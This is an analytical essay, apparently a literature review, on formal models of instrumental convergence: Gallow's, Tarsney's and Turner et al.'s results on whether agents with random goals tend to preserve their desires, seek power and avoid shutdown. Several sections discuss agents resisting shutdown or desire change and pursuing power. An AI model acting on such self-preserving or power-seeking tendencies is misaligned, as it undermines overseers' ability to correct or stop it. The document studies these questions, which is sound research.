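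This result is consistent with the even odds between any two acts, because waiting covers more than one plan. The agent is as likely to prefer *a* to *b* as *b* to *a*, and the same goes for *a* and each of *c*, *d* and *e*. But *a* is worth taking on the first day only if the agent prefers it to all four.

The bias towards later choices can conflict with the bias against leaving things to chance. Suppose an agent can either take prize *a* now or wait and choose between *b* and *c*. If the three prizes are equally uncertain, the agent waits with probability 2/3. If *a* is a sure outcome, *b* and *c* are each a coin toss between two outcomes, and the utilities of the outcomes follow the same normal distribution, the probability of waiting falls to 63 per cent. However uncertain *b* and *c* are, it can't fall below one half, because the agent takes *a* only if it prefers *a* to *b*, which has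 probability one half.

But if waiting would mean giving up more than one good plan, the agent may be unlikely to wait, even if waiting would give it more choices. Suppose it can stick with two familiar plans, each with a sure outcome, or build a machine that makes three new plans possible. Each new plan could lead to any of a vast number of outcomes, so its average value will be close to the overall average, μ. Although three of the five plans involve building the machine, the agent will build it only if both familiar outcomes are worse than average, which has a probability of about 1/4.

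### Keeping one's desires

The same kind of calculation supports one item on Bostrom's list, that agents tend to preserve their present desires. Suppose an agent will choose between *a* and *b*, and can first change its desires so that it would choose *a*. If it cares only about which one it gets, it can't lose by keeping its present desires. If it prefers *a*, it will get *a* either way, and if it prefers *b*, it will get *b* only if it keeps its present desires.

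In a grand-world version, the agent may also care about whether its desires change. It could end up in one of three worlds: it keeps its desires and gets *a*, keeps them and gets *b*, or changes them and gets *a*. If the worlds' utilities are independent and have the same distribution, each world is equally likely to be the best. The agent keeps its desires in two of the three, so it chooses to keep them with probability 2/3. Gallow concludes only that the probability is above one half, but he thinks the same mechanism applies to many other decisions, and he calls desire preservation the most plausible item on the list.

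Not every agent does best by preserving its current desires. Gallow imagines an agent with two buttons whose only desire is to press the left one as often as possible. Pressing the left button makes it want to press the right one, and pressing the right button makes it want to press the left. The agent can keep its present desire only by pressing the right button, which does nothing to satisfy that desire. It does better to press the left one and let its desires change.

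*A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (2025) argues that instrumental rationality never requires an agent to preserve its goals. An agent is instrumentally irrational if it doesn't take the means to a goal it has, but once it has abandoned a goal, not pursuing that goal is no longer such a failure. This seems right about an agent whose goals have drifted. It is less convincing about Gallow's agent, which decides whether to change its desires while it still has the old ones. If that agent prefers *b* to *a* and cares about nothing else, choosing a change that will lead it to take *a* is a bad choice by the desires it has when choosing.

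In an online discussion of a draft of his paper, a reader asked Gallow whether wanting to preserve a goal implies wanting to survive, since a dead agent has lost its goal. He replied that an agent that dies has neither kept nor changed its desires, and that he had found a bias only against changing them. His agent's utility function also ranks worlds in which it dies early or never exists, so the result gives an agent no reason to resist being destroyed. But Gallow accepts that an agent may be unwilling to let us shut it down if our purpose is to change its desires.

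### More choices without more safety

A bias towards later choices does not always bring a bias towards survival, even though an agent usually has to be alive to make choices. Gallow's counterexample is a game of Russian roulette. The agent can take a safe option, which keeps it alive and ends the game, or play a round, which kills it with probability 1/6. If it survives the round, it gets the same choice again. Most of the available plans begin by playing, and only one takes the safe option immediately. Gallow concludes that, other things being equal, a resolute agent with random desires is much more likely to play than to stay safe, and that a sophisticated agent is also more likely to play, but by a smaller margin.

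To see why, suppose the agent can play at most twice. It has three plans: don't play, play once and stop, or play twice. If each were equally likely to be the best, it would play with probability 2/3. The plans that involve playing leave more to chance, so the probability is a little lower, about 64 per cent if the utilities of the five possible histories are independent and follow the same normal distribution. An agent that chooses to play twice dies with probability 11/36, or about 31 per cent. Allowing more rounds would make the agent more likely to play at all, because not playing would have to be better than a larger number of alternatives.

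The result relies heavily on independence, which requires the agent to care as much about the difference between surviving one round and surviving two as about the difference between living and dying. If the agent instead regards all the histories in which it survives as equally good, and all those in which it dies as equally good, it will play only if it prefers to die. The probability of that is 1/2, so the bias towards playing disappears, but no bias towards survival replaces it. Survival has an advantage when it gives the agent additional choices that matter to it, as in the Pac-Man example. In roulette, the safe option ends the game, and the agent can reach further choices only by risking its life.

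### What the model leaves out

Several readers of Gallow's draft thought he had missed the point of instrumental convergence. One objected that none of the decisions in the draft includes anything like acquiring resources or improving technology, and that the thesis is about getting into a better position to pursue one's goals later. This reader proposed a more realistic test, in which an agent acts for a million steps in a world described by a thousand numbers. Ordinary acts make small changes to those numbers, but the agent can also make itself more intelligent, build technology that makes its later changes larger, or gather resources to spend later. The reader expected that doing these things early would serve most random goals.

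Gallow replied that he was proving things about every decision, including the one in the reader's example. He saw two opposing biases in that example. More plans begin with an act that opens up further choices, but those plans are also less predictable. He said he had no idea which bias would be stronger.

The reader answered that the best plan could almost always be one that improves technology first, even if any two plans are equally likely to beat each other. A plan that makes a million small changes, for example, may well be as likely to beat a given plan that first improves technology as to lose to it. This is correct, and Take or Wait has the same structure. The best plan there usually involves waiting, even though each prize is as likely to be worse than *a* as better. The reader added that the number of acts available at each step could stay the same after the improvement, in which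 case Gallow's two biases wouldn't apply.

Suppose an agent has ten turns to move a slider that starts at 0. On each turn, it can move the slider one step left or right, or leave it alone, so it can finish at any of 21 positions, from −10 to 10. Or it can use the first turn to get a technological upgrade that makes each later move ten steps long. It can then finish at any multiple of ten from −90 to 90, which gives 19 positions. Three positions, −10, 0 and 10, can be reached either way, so there are 37 in all.

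If the agent cares only about where the slider finishes, and the utilities of the positions are independent draws from one distribution, the best position is equally likely to be any of the 37. The agent needs the upgrade to reach the best position with probability 16/37, or 43 per cent, and must forgo the upgrade to reach it with probability 18/37, or 49 per cent. The upgrade lets the agent move the slider much further, but it is no advantage because it doesn't let the agent reach more positions.

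Suppose the agent wants the slider as close as possible to a target that is equally likely to be any whole number from −90 to 90. The upgrade is strictly better for 150 of the 181 targets, or 83 per cent, and strictly worse for 18. Moving further is valuable here because nearby positions have similar values. The independence assumption rules out this similarity, which removes much of the ordinary reason for wanting better tools.

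Other readers objected to independence directly, arguing that an agent will usually value similar worlds similarly. Some of Gallow's results hold without independence. The even odds between any two acts require only that the reflected desires be as likely as the originals, which can be true even if similar worlds have similar utilities. But the lower limit on the probability of each act does not hold without independence. If an agent hardly cares how an outcome comes about, a coin toss between two outcomes will almost never be better than both the act that guarantees one and the act that guarantees the other, even in a grand world.

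Tarsney assumes only that swapping utilities between outcomes leaves the probability of the assignment unchanged, not that the utilities are independent. But this weaker assumption also prevents us from treating some outcomes as more alike than others. Assuming no ties, each of the slider's 37 positions would still be equally likely to be the best, and the upgrade would have no advantage.

Gallow answered his critics by asking what distribution they would use instead. He said he had chosen the most natural one he could think of and was trying to be charitable to the thesis. His question is a reasonable challenge to anyone who says that "most goals" favour acquiring resources. But the slider shows that two distributions can each look like a fair way to represent ignorance and still lead to different conclusions about whether an agent will want better tools.

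Gallow calls Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis "mostly false," which is a harsher verdict than his results support. His reason is that, for most of the means on Bostrom's list, there are decisions in which an agent with random desires is no more likely to pursue them than not. But Bostrom claimed that these means are useful in a wide range of situations, which is compatible with many exceptions. Settling the matter would require knowing how common the exceptions are among the decisions that agents actually face, and Gallow says he knows of no natural way to assign probabilities to decisions.

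## Power as the range of outcomes an agent can bring about

Tarsney thinks that many of the items on Bostrom's list are useful because they give an agent power, so he tests power itself, which he defines as the ability to influence the probabilities of outcomes, whatever the agent wants. His results are more favorable to instrumental convergence than Gallow's, but they apply only when one branch of a decision tree clearly gives more power than another. He also proves that no ranking by power can compare every pair of branches and still predict what agents will choose.

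### Counting lotteries instead of outcomes

Suppose a committee will build an airport to the north, east or west of a city. A lobbyist prefers some sites to others, but we don't know which. If she has no influence, each site has a chance of 1/3, and that is the only lottery she can get. With a veto, she can rule out any one site, leaving the other two with a chance of 1/2 each. With a boost, she can raise the chance of any one site to 3/5, leaving the other two with 1/5 each. She can also choose her plan at random. For example, if she tosses a coin to decide whether to veto north or east, west has a chance of 1/2 and the other two have 1/4 each.

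In Tarsney's model, each branch leads to a smaller decision tree, which makes available one lottery for each strategy the agent could follow from there. The trees are finite, and there are at least three possible outcomes. With exactly three, we can draw every lottery as a point in a triangle whose corners are the sure outcomes. Having no influence gives the lobbyist only the point at the centre. The veto gives her the triangle whose corners are the midpoints of the three sides. The boost gives her a slightly smaller triangle whose corners point towards the sure outcomes.

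Tarsney assumes only three things about the distribution of the agent's random utility function. It is symmetric, so swapping utilities between outcomes doesn't change how likely an assignment is. Every range of utilities has some chance of containing the agent's. And there is no chance that the agent is indifferent between all the outcomes, because such an agent would in effect have no goals.

He then defines three strengths of instrumental convergence. Suppose some relation ranks one branch above another, and the agent must choose between the two. The relation is *weakly* convergent if the agent is at least as likely to choose the higher-ranked branch as the other, *strictly* convergent if it is more likely to, and *absolutely* convergent if it does so with probability 1. In each case, this must hold for every distribution of utilities that meets the three conditions.

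### Four ways to have more power

Tarsney proposes four relations, and assigns each a strength:

| Relation | What the more powerful branch offers | Convergence |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | every lottery on the other branch, and more | strict |
| Interiority | every lottery on the other branch, with room to move in every direction from each | absolute |
| Permuted inclusion | as for inclusion, after relabelling the outcomes | weak |
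| Permuted interiority | as for interiority, after relabelling the outcomes | strict |

A friend on the committee who can veto only the northern site gives the lobbyist more power in the sense of inclusion, because she can still have the original lottery by asking him not to use the veto. If she likes north less than the average of the other two sites, she gains from his help. Otherwise she is indifferent to it, and in the model indifferent agents choose at random. So if she gains with probability *g*, she accepts the help with probability *g* + (1 − *g*)/2, which is more than 1/2 whenever *g* is above zero.

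Tarsney proves that *g* is always above zero. If a larger set contains a lottery that a smaller set lacks, some utility function ranks that lottery above everything in the smaller set. Utility functions close enough to that one do the same, and the agent has some chance of having one of them.

This tendency depends on how the agent breaks ties. Suppose the friend's help costs the lobbyist a postage stamp. She now accepts only if she would use the veto, which has probability *g*. If nearly all agents find two of the sites excellent and the third terrible, *g* is about 1/3, and about two thirds of agents will refuse. A tiny cost can therefore lead most agents to refuse additional power that most would otherwise favor.

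Interiority is more robust because the boost lets the lobbyist shift probability from the even lottery towards any site. Whatever her preferences, she can therefore do better than she would with no influence, unless she is indifferent between all three sites. If trying to get the boost might backfire and guarantee her least favorite site, she would accept at least a 1/6 risk of that, whatever her preferences.

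This partly answers Gallow's complaint about birthday candles. Tarsney concedes that his first two results are elementary, but points out that they predict more than a preference for gains that require no sacrifice. An agent may give something up for a branch that is better by inclusion, and almost surely will for one that is better by interiority.

### Relabelling the outcomes

A veto over the northern site seems to give the lobbyist the same amount of power as a veto over the eastern site, though neither set of lotteries includes the other. Tarsney argues that if we don't know what an agent wants, our measure of its power shouldn't depend on *which* outcomes it can influence. His last two relations therefore let us relabel the outcomes before comparing the sets.

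Permuted inclusion doesn't guarantee that the agent is likelier to choose the larger set. Tarsney gives an example with two branches, which we can restate in terms of airports:

| | North | East | West |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up: the only lottery | 3/6 | 2/6 | 1/6 |
| Down: first lottery | 2/6 | 3/6 | 1/6 |
| Down: second lottery | 1/6 | 4/6 | 1/6 |

The lower branch offers the upper branch's lottery with the labels "north" and "east" swapped, plus a second lottery, so it gives more power. But agents that prefer north to east go up, agents with the opposite preference go down, and the two preferences are equally likely. The second lottery helps only agents that would have gone down without it.

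Tarsney's claim that permuted inclusion is at least weakly convergent needs a restriction that he doesn't state. Consider three plans that each lead to a single lottery:

| | North | East | West |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan 1 | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Plan 2 | 10% | 60% | 30% |
| Plan 3 | 30% | 10% | 60% |

Relabelling the sites turns any of these plans into any other, so by permuted inclusion each gives at least as much power as the others. Weak convergence would then require even odds between any two. But suppose that nearly every agent cares about just one site, with each site equally likely. Agents that want east or west prefer plan 2 to plan 1, and only those that want north prefer plan 1. The agent therefore chooses plan 2 over plan 1 with probability about 2/3. For the same reason, it tends to choose plan 1 over plan 3, and plan 3 over plan 2.

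The claim is true if the relabelling only swaps outcomes in pairs. Swapping the agent's utilities in the same pairs then turns each way of preferring one branch into an equally likely way of preferring the other. Getting from plan 1 to plan 2 requires moving all three labels round in a circle, which is not a set of swaps. Thorstad includes the restriction to swaps when he restates a similar theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues about agents that maximise reward.

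Permuted interiority needs the same restriction. With it, the relation is strictly convergent because some agents are nearly indifferent between the smaller set and its relabelled copy. Suppose an agent slightly prefers the smaller set. The larger set contains the copy with room to spare in every direction, so it also contains something a little better than the best lottery in the copy. If the agent's preference is slight enough, it will choose the larger set anyway. These agents make the larger set the more likely choice, where the odds would otherwise be even. The relation isn't absolutely convergent, because the smaller set can still offer what a particular agent wants. For example, if one branch gives a fixed 80 per cent chance of north, and the other lets the agent make small adjustments around an 80 per cent chance of east, an agent that wants north will choose the first.

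### Survival and resources

Tarsney uses inclusion and interiority to support some of the older claims about instrumental convergence. A dead agent can only do nothing, so it has one lottery. If it could get the same lottery by surviving and doing nothing, surviving gives it everything that dying would, and usually more. If the lobbyist dies before the meeting, the committee picks a site at random, but if she lives, she can either use her veto or sit in silence and let the committee pick at random anyway.

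This assumes that the committee treats a silent lobbyist the same way as a dead one. If her opponents prepare for the meeting because she will be there, her silence won't produce the same lottery as her death would have. Even under the assumption, some agents may gain nothing by surviving, such as a lobbyist who wants north when the committee would certainly choose north without her.

The argument is about choosing between living and dying when the agent gives up nothing by living, so it doesn't conflict with Gallow's Russian roulette example, where the safe option keeps the agent alive but gives it no further choices.

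Information also falls under inclusion, because an agent can ignore what it learns, as in Good's theorem. Money, energy and computing power fall under interiority if they raise the agent's chances at *whatever* it tries to do, though Tarsney says this involves quite a bit of idealisation. The branch on which the lobbyist raises money must still offer every lottery she would have had without raising it, and it doesn't if raising the money takes a month and the committee votes next week. Gallow's point about becoming a billionaire also applies, because the branch includes what the agent gives up to get the resource.

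Tarsney accepts that real choices will rarely if ever satisfy inclusion or interiority exactly, since almost every act rules something out. He compares his results to Good's theorem, which is informative even though information is almost never free. This defence works better for interiority than for inclusion, because a small enough cost doesn't change the agent's choice under interiority, while under inclusion even the price of a stamp can change it.

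### Why no ranking covers every case

None of the four relations ranks the veto against the boost. Of the two, only the veto can reduce a site's chance to zero, and only the boost can raise it to 3/5. Relabelling the sites doesn't change this, because both abilities apply to all three in the same way. Tarsney uses this pair of trees to prove that no complete ranking can predict what agents will choose.

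| Utilities of the three sites | With the veto | With the boost |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 1 | 1 | 4/5 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1/2 | 3/5 |

The first agent wants to avoid one bad site, and the veto lets it do so for certain. The second wants the best possible chance of getting the one good site, so it prefers the boost. If nearly all agents are of the first kind, with each site equally likely to be the bad one, a random agent almost always chooses the veto. If nearly all are of the second kind, it almost always chooses the boost. Both distributions can meet Tarsney's conditions, as long as each leaves a small chance of every other kind of utility function. A complete ranking must put the veto above the boost, below it or level with it, and any of these rankings predicts the wrong choice for at least one of the two distributions.

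The proof works for any larger number of outcomes. With ten sites, the veto gives each of the other nine a 1/9 chance, and Tarsney's version of the boost gives one site a 3/12 chance and each of the others a 1/12 chance. The easy-to-please agent gets 1 from the veto and 11/12 from the boost. The hard-to-please agent gets 1/9 from the veto and 1/4 from the boost.

We can also see what an observer would need to know. Return to three sites, and give the agent's best site a utility of 1, its worst 0 and the other *m*. The veto is worth (1 + *m*)/2 and the boost is worth (3 + *m*)/5, so the agent chooses the veto if *m* is greater than 1/3. How often that happens depends on the distribution:

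| How the utilities are distributed | Probability of choosing the veto |
|---|---|
| two excellent sites and one terrible one | close to 100% |
| independent, normal | 68% |
| independent, uniform | 67% |
| independent, exponential | 50% |
| one excellent site and two terrible ones | close to 0% |

Tarsney considers scoring every branch by the highest probability the agent could give each set of outcomes, such as "north or east", averaged over all the sets. The veto scores 0.69 and the boost 0.65. This score gives the wrong prediction for agents that are hard to please, although it seems a reasonable measure of power.

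If we knew the distribution of goals, we could work out how often agents choose the veto over the boost, but we still might not have a score that is always higher for the likelier choice in a pair. We know the distribution in the example with three plans, but such a score would have to put plan 2 above plan 1, plan 1 above plan 3, and plan 3 above plan 2, which is impossible.

Tarsney's paper was still under review in August 2025, according to his CV (Tarsney 2025). Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, cites it among the criticisms of arguments that assume a distribution over goals, and builds a measure of power that doesn't need one. He studies a person who takes advice from an AI system and has a single utility function. On his definition, one position gives at least as much power as another if it lets the agent bring about every future that the other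 does. Equivalently, it is at least as good for *every* utility function. The ranking is again incomplete. For example, Oberman says that ranking someone who is rich but housebound against someone who is poor but mobile requires a further input, such as a utility function.

### Absolute power

Absolute power is the ability to bring about any outcome for certain. For the lobbyist, this means being able to choose any lottery in the triangle. The triangle contains every other set, so no agent that maximises expected utility can do better with a different one. But some agents can do equally well with less. An agent with utilities of 0, 1 and 1 already gets 1 from the veto, so absolute power would add nothing.

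Nobody is likely to have absolute power, but Tarsney shows that *nearly* absolute power is nearly as attractive. Suppose the lobbyist could give any site a 99 per cent chance and leave the other two with half a per cent each. She would choose this over the veto unless *m* was above about 0.99. If the utilities are independent and uniform, the probability that she chooses it over the veto is 99 per cent, compared with only 33 per cent for the boost. As an ability approaches absolute power, fewer kinds of agent prefer something else, and we need to know less about an agent's goals to predict its choice.

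Tarsney leaves it to future research to calculate how often agents would seek power when they might fail and failure would be costly. In the airport example, we can work out how much risk an agent would take. Suppose the lobbyist can try for absolute power, but if she fails, the committee will choose her worst site. The highest risk of failure she would accept depends on what she has already:

| What she has now | *m* = 0 | *m* = 1/2 | *m* close to 1 |
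|---|---|---|---|
| no influence | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| the boost | 2/5 | 3/10 | 1/5 |
| the veto | 1/2 | 1/4 | close to 0 |
| a guarantee of her favorite site | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The highest risk of failure that a lobbyist with no influence would accept is at least 1/3, whichever sites she prefers, while a lobbyist who already expects to get what she wants would accept no risk. If failure led to something much worse than an airport in the wrong place, such as prison, all the non-zero figures would be lower. Tarsney makes the same two exceptions, for agents who already have very good prospects and for cases where seeking power has serious downsides.

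He expects both exceptions to matter more in a world with many strong agents, where nobody can get close to absolute power. Seeking power there is usually risky, and it can rule out things an agent might want more, such as a quiet private life. Suppose the lobbyist is certain to have a quiet life if she stays out of the airport dispute. If she joins it, she gets her choice of site with probability *s*, and otherwise an opponent picks the site she likes least. If her utilities for the four outcomes are independent and uniform, she joins with probability 1/4 + *s*/2. That is 75 per cent if she is sure to win, 50 per cent if her chances are even, and 30 per cent if she has one chance in ten.

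Tarsney leaves open whether one agent's power comes at the expense of another's. His definition allows several agents to have absolute power at once, if each would give way to any of the others.

### Why Tarsney and Gallow reach different verdicts

Tarsney concludes that there is "a non-trivial grain of truth" in the claim that power is a convergent instrumental goal, while Gallow calls Bostrom's thesis mostly false. They disagree partly because they test different things. Gallow asks whether agents tend to pursue particular means, such as better technology, in decisions of every kind. Tarsney defines power by the lotteries available to the agent and considers only decisions in which one branch offers more of them. Gallow does find a bias towards acts that allow more choices later, which is close to Tarsney's result, but denies that it is a bias towards power in any natural sense of the word.

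Another reason is that they let agents care about different things. Different branches can lead to the same outcome in Tarsney's examples, but not in Gallow's grand worlds. If the lobbyist might object to using influence at all, "north, with a favor from a friend" and "north, without one" are different outcomes. The two branches then have no outcomes in common, so neither set of lotteries can include the other. Permuted interiority can't apply either, because each branch gives no chance to the outcomes on the other, so its lotteries can't move in those directions.

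An example in Tarsney's appendix has this problem. One branch lets the agent choose outcome 1 or outcome 2, and the other tosses a coin between outcomes 3 and 4. He presents it as a case of permuted interiority, but it doesn't strictly qualify because the first branch can't reach outcomes 3 and 4. The agent is still more likely to take the first branch. Either pair of outcomes is equally likely to have the higher average utility, but on the first branch the agent gets the better outcome of the pair, not the average. If the utilities are independent and uniform, the agent takes the first branch with probability 17/24, or about 71 per cent. So there can still be a tendency towards more power in grand worlds, but without the certainty that Tarsney gets from interiority.

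Gallow and Tarsney also make different assumptions about the distribution of goals. Gallow assumes independence and symmetry about the mean, which rules out the populations Tarsney uses in his incompleteness proof, where nearly all agents are easy to please or nearly all are hard to please. The same assumptions restore even odds between any two of the three airport plans. Gallow's stronger assumptions therefore let him give probabilities where Tarsney can't, but those probabilities are reliable only to the extent that the assumptions are. The assumptions don't fit well when an agent has one narrow aim and nearly every outcome is equally worthless to it.

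Tarsney's and Turner's models both treat an agent's values as if they could just as easily have been assigned to different outcomes, and Thorstad objects to this. He imagines valuing helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. He doesn't believe he could just as easily have had the reverse values, because people learn their values, and learning is not equally likely to produce both assignments. This is a good objection to symmetry as a claim about which agents are likely to exist. But Tarsney uses this symmetry to represent an observer's ignorance, and says he has given no argument that the goals of future AI agents will be close to random. Symmetry stops being an accurate description of the observer's knowledge once the observer learns something about how an agent acquired its goals.

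## Theorems about agents that maximise reward

Tarsney's lobbyist makes a few choices before the committee builds an airport, but engineers often train artificial agents to act over and over, collecting rewards along the way. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) proved that in many such settings, most ways of assigning the rewards make it best for the agent to keep its options open and avoid shutdown. Their proof assumes no particular distribution of goals, but it uses "most" in a special sense.

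### States, policies and visits

Turner and colleagues model the agent's world as a Markov decision process. At each step, the world is in one of a finite number of states, and the agent picks an action. The probability of each possible next state depends only on the current state and the action. Each state has a reward, which the agent receives whenever it is in that state. A policy specifies which action the agent takes in each state.

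The discount rate, γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for every step of delay. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, which adds up to 10. An agent with γ near 0 gives little weight to rewards beyond the next step, and the weight on later rewards grows as γ approaches 1. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected total of discounted rewards.

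The main example in the paper has eight states. From the start state, the agent can shut down, enter a left room or enter a right room, and it can never go back. The shutdown state leads only to itself. Each room has a doorway and two corners, and from the doorway the agent can go to either corner. In the right room, it can stay in either corner or move between them. In the left room, it can stay in the lower corner, but from the upper corner it has to move to the lower one on the next step.

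A visit distribution gives the discounted time a policy spends in each state. Suppose γ = 1/2 and the agent enters the right room, goes to the upper corner and stays there. It spends 1 unit in the start state, 1/2 in the doorway, and 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1/2 in the corner. The policy's value is the sum of each state's visits multiplied by its reward. The set of visit distributions available from a state therefore describes everything the agent can do from there, much as a set of lotteries does in Tarsney's model. The shutdown state has only one visit distribution. The lower left corner has two, since the agent can stay or keep moving back and forth. The lower right corner has three, because the agent can also move to the upper corner and stay there.

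### Formal power

Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and they measure it with the formula

power(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V\*(s, γ) − R(s)].

Here R(s) is the reward in state s, V\*(s, γ) is the value of the best policy starting from s, and E is the average over some distribution of reward functions. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent is already in s and can't change that reward. The factor in front keeps the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. Suppose the rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and γ = 0.9. The shutdown state gives an average reward of 0.5 at every step, for a discounted total of 5. Subtracting the first 0.5 leaves 4.5, and multiplying by 0.1/0.9 gives a formal power of 0.5.

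| Formal power of | γ near 0 | γ = 1/2 | γ near 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| the shutdown state | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| the left room's doorway | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| the right room's doorway | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

An agent in either doorway can reach the better of two corners on its next step, and the better of two uniform draws is worth 2/3 on average. A very impatient agent cares only about that step, so the rooms are equally good for it. A patient agent that prefers the upper corner does worse in the left room, where it can spend only half its time in that corner.

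If an agent can move between two states in one step in either direction, the states' formal power differs by at most 1 − γ times the range of possible rewards. This bound is close to zero for a very patient agent, whose γ is near 1, so only steps that it can't easily undo can change formal power much.

Unlike Tarsney's relations, this measure gives every state a number and so ranks them all. But the ranking depends on the distribution of rewards. If we are certain that the agent gets a reward of 1 for being shut down and 0 for everything else, the shutdown state has the maximum possible power.

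Formal power also counts options that the agent doesn't know how to use. Turner and colleagues point out that some policy would lead you to choose the winning lottery ticket, but that it seems wrong to say you have the power to win the lottery. They offer a second version of the measure, which replaces the best policy with the best policy the agent knows about. On this version, an agent can gain power by learning, without moving to a different state.

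### What "most reward functions" means

To avoid relying on one distribution, Turner and colleagues take any reward function and consider every way of rearranging its rewards among the states. They then ask how many rearrangements favor each action.

Suppose two of the eight states have a reward of 1 and the rest have 0. There are 28 ways to choose the two states. Take an agent so patient that it cares only about its average reward in the long run. If the rewards are in the upper left corner and one of the right corners, going right gives it an average of 1 and going left only 1/2. Going through all 28 cases in this way gives the following counts:

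| Comparison | Only the first is optimal | Only the second is optimal | Both or neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| right against left | 11 | 8 | 9 |
| right against shutdown | 11 | 5 | 12 |
| left against shutdown | 9 | 6 | 13 |

Turner and colleagues take a reward function and consider every way of rearranging which state gets which reward. They compare their test to a vote among these rearrangements. An inequality holds for "most" reward functions if, whichever reward function we start from, at least as many rearrangements satisfy it as satisfy the opposite inequality. They apply the same test to distributions over reward functions. A tie is enough, so "most" can mean exactly half.

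The theorems also need a way to compare sets of options in different places. One set of visit distributions contains a copy of another if we can turn every member of the second into a member of the first by swapping the labels of states in pairs. For example, we can swap each corner of the left room with the matching corner of the right room. Staying in the lower left corner then becomes staying in the lower right corner, and moving back and forth on the left becomes moving back and forth on the right, so the options in the right room contain a copy of those in the left. The reverse isn't true, because an agent in the left room can't stay in the upper corner. The swaps must be in pairs for the same reason as in Tarsney's model, where moving three labels round in a circle could reverse the result.

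The first main theorem is that if the options in one state contain a copy of those in another, the first state has at least as much formal power for most distributions of rewards. The second theorem compares two actions, A and B. If what the agent can do after A contains a copy of what it can do after B, and it can't reach any of the states involved without first taking one of these actions, then for most distributions of rewards A is at least as likely to be optimal as B. Both theorems hold for every discount rate.

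The second theorem follows from the same kind of swap that Tarsney uses. If a reward function makes going left better than going right, swapping the rewards of the matching states in the two rooms makes going right better, because the right room now offers at least what the left room did before, and the left room at most what the right room did. Every reward function that favors left therefore has its own partner that favors right.

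Each vote compares only two actions, and different reward functions can make up each majority. With independent, uniform rewards and a very patient agent, right beats left for 60 per cent of reward functions, right beats shutdown for 67 per cent, and left beats shutdown for 58 per cent. But the full order, with right best and shutdown worst, holds for only 29 per cent.

### Patient agents and shutdown

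Because exact copies are hard to find in realistic environments, Turner and colleagues prove a third theorem, for agents that maximise their average reward over an unlimited future. The states such an agent passes through before settling into a pattern don't affect this average, so only the patterns matter, such as staying in one state or repeating a cycle. The agent tends to end up in the larger of two sets of patterns if the larger contains a copy of the smaller and neither set shares any states with the remaining patterns.

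It follows that the agent tends not to settle in any particular state if it could settle in another one instead. This is a modest result for an ordinary state. A robot will probably not stay forever in one given spot in a room, but it may well walk across that spot. But an agent can't leave shutdown once it enters, so if it tends not to end up there, it tends to avoid shutdown altogether.

A simple example shows how much patience matters. Suppose action A leads to a junction where the agent can choose among three lasting end states, and action B leads straight to a single lasting end state. All the rewards are independent and identically distributed. A very patient agent wants the best of the four end states, and each is equally likely to be the best, so it chooses A with probability 3/4. An agent that cares only about the next step compares the junction's reward with that of B's end state,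 so it chooses A with probability 1/2. If the rewards are uniformly distributed, an agent with discount factor γ chooses A with probability 1/2 + γ/4, which is 62.5 per cent for γ = 1/2 and 72.5 per cent for γ = 0.9.

The same kind of calculation for the two rooms shows that a very patient agent has a 47 per cent probability of going right, 29 per cent of going left and 24 per cent of shutting itself down. Each of the two corners on the right is as likely as shutdown to be the best outcome, so the agent is twice as likely to go right as to shut itself down.

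Turner examined the size of the effect in a blog post, *The More Power At Stake, The Stronger Instrumental Convergence Gets*. In one example, the agent can take some candy now, or wait and then choose between chocolate and a hug. If a reward function makes candy the best of the three, swapping candy's reward with that of either chocolate or a hug makes waiting better. At least twice as many rearrangements of the rewards therefore favor waiting as favor candy, so waiting is optimal in at least 2/3 of them. This holds for every reward function, so it doesn't require independent rewards. In general, if one set of options contains *n* separate copies of another, the larger set is optimal in at least *n*/(*n* + 1) of the rearrangements.

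If dying allows two end states and living allows 51, the larger set contains 25 separate copies of the smaller, so living is optimal in at least 25/26, or 96.2 per cent, of the rearrangements. Turner conjectured that the bound could use the exact ratio of 51 to 2 instead of the whole number of copies, which would raise it only slightly. He later included such a bound in his doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022). In 2023, he added a note to the blog post saying that he still thought its narrow claims were correct, but that they were irrelevant to alignment in practice because reward functions are not the goals of trained systems.

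Keeping options open commonly gives an agent more power and is commonly the best choice, but the two do not always occur together. Suppose a traveller can take a direct road to a junction that leads to two towns, or a roundabout road to one that leads to those two and a third. If the towns' values are independent and uniform, the second junction has more formal power for a very patient traveller, 3/4 compared with 2/3. But if she would rather not waste time, she takes the roundabout road only when the third town is the best, which has probability 1/3. Turner and colleagues give an example with the same figures. The traveller would be glad to be at the second junction but usually has no reason to go there, which illustrates Gallow's distinction between having power and pursuing it.

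The theorem may not apply when an action has a random outcome. Suppose one action lets a patient agent choose among three lasting end states, and another sends it to one of ten others at random. If rewards are independent and uniformly distributed, choosing is better than the random draw 86 per cent of the time. But if only one of the 13 end states has any reward, the random draw is better in ten cases out of 13, because a small chance of getting the reward is better than none. Swapping labels can't turn a random draw into a sure end state, so the theorem doesn't apply to this choice. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that irregular randomness can make their conditions hard to satisfy. Turner expects environments that almost have the right symmetries to almost obey the theorems, but he has only sketched an argument for this.

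### Several choices in a row

An agent that avoids shutdown once may have to avoid it again later. Suppose a patient agent can pass two exits, and beyond the second it can choose between two lasting end states. If each exit leads to its own end state, there are four end states in all. The agent passes the first exit with probability 3/4 and, if it does, passes the second with probability 2/3, so it passes both with probability 1/2. If both exits lead to the same shutdown state, there are only three end states, and the agent passes both exits with probability 2/3.

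The difference grows with the number of exits. If 100 exits lead to 100 different end states, the agent passes them all with probability 2/102, or about 2 per cent. If all 100 lead to the same shutdown state, the probability is still 2/3, because an agent that prefers a different end state has the same reason to pass every exit. Turner makes the same point about a case in which staying alive is strictly better for 99.99 per cent of the rearrangements. Those reward functions favor avoiding death in every situation the agent might reach.

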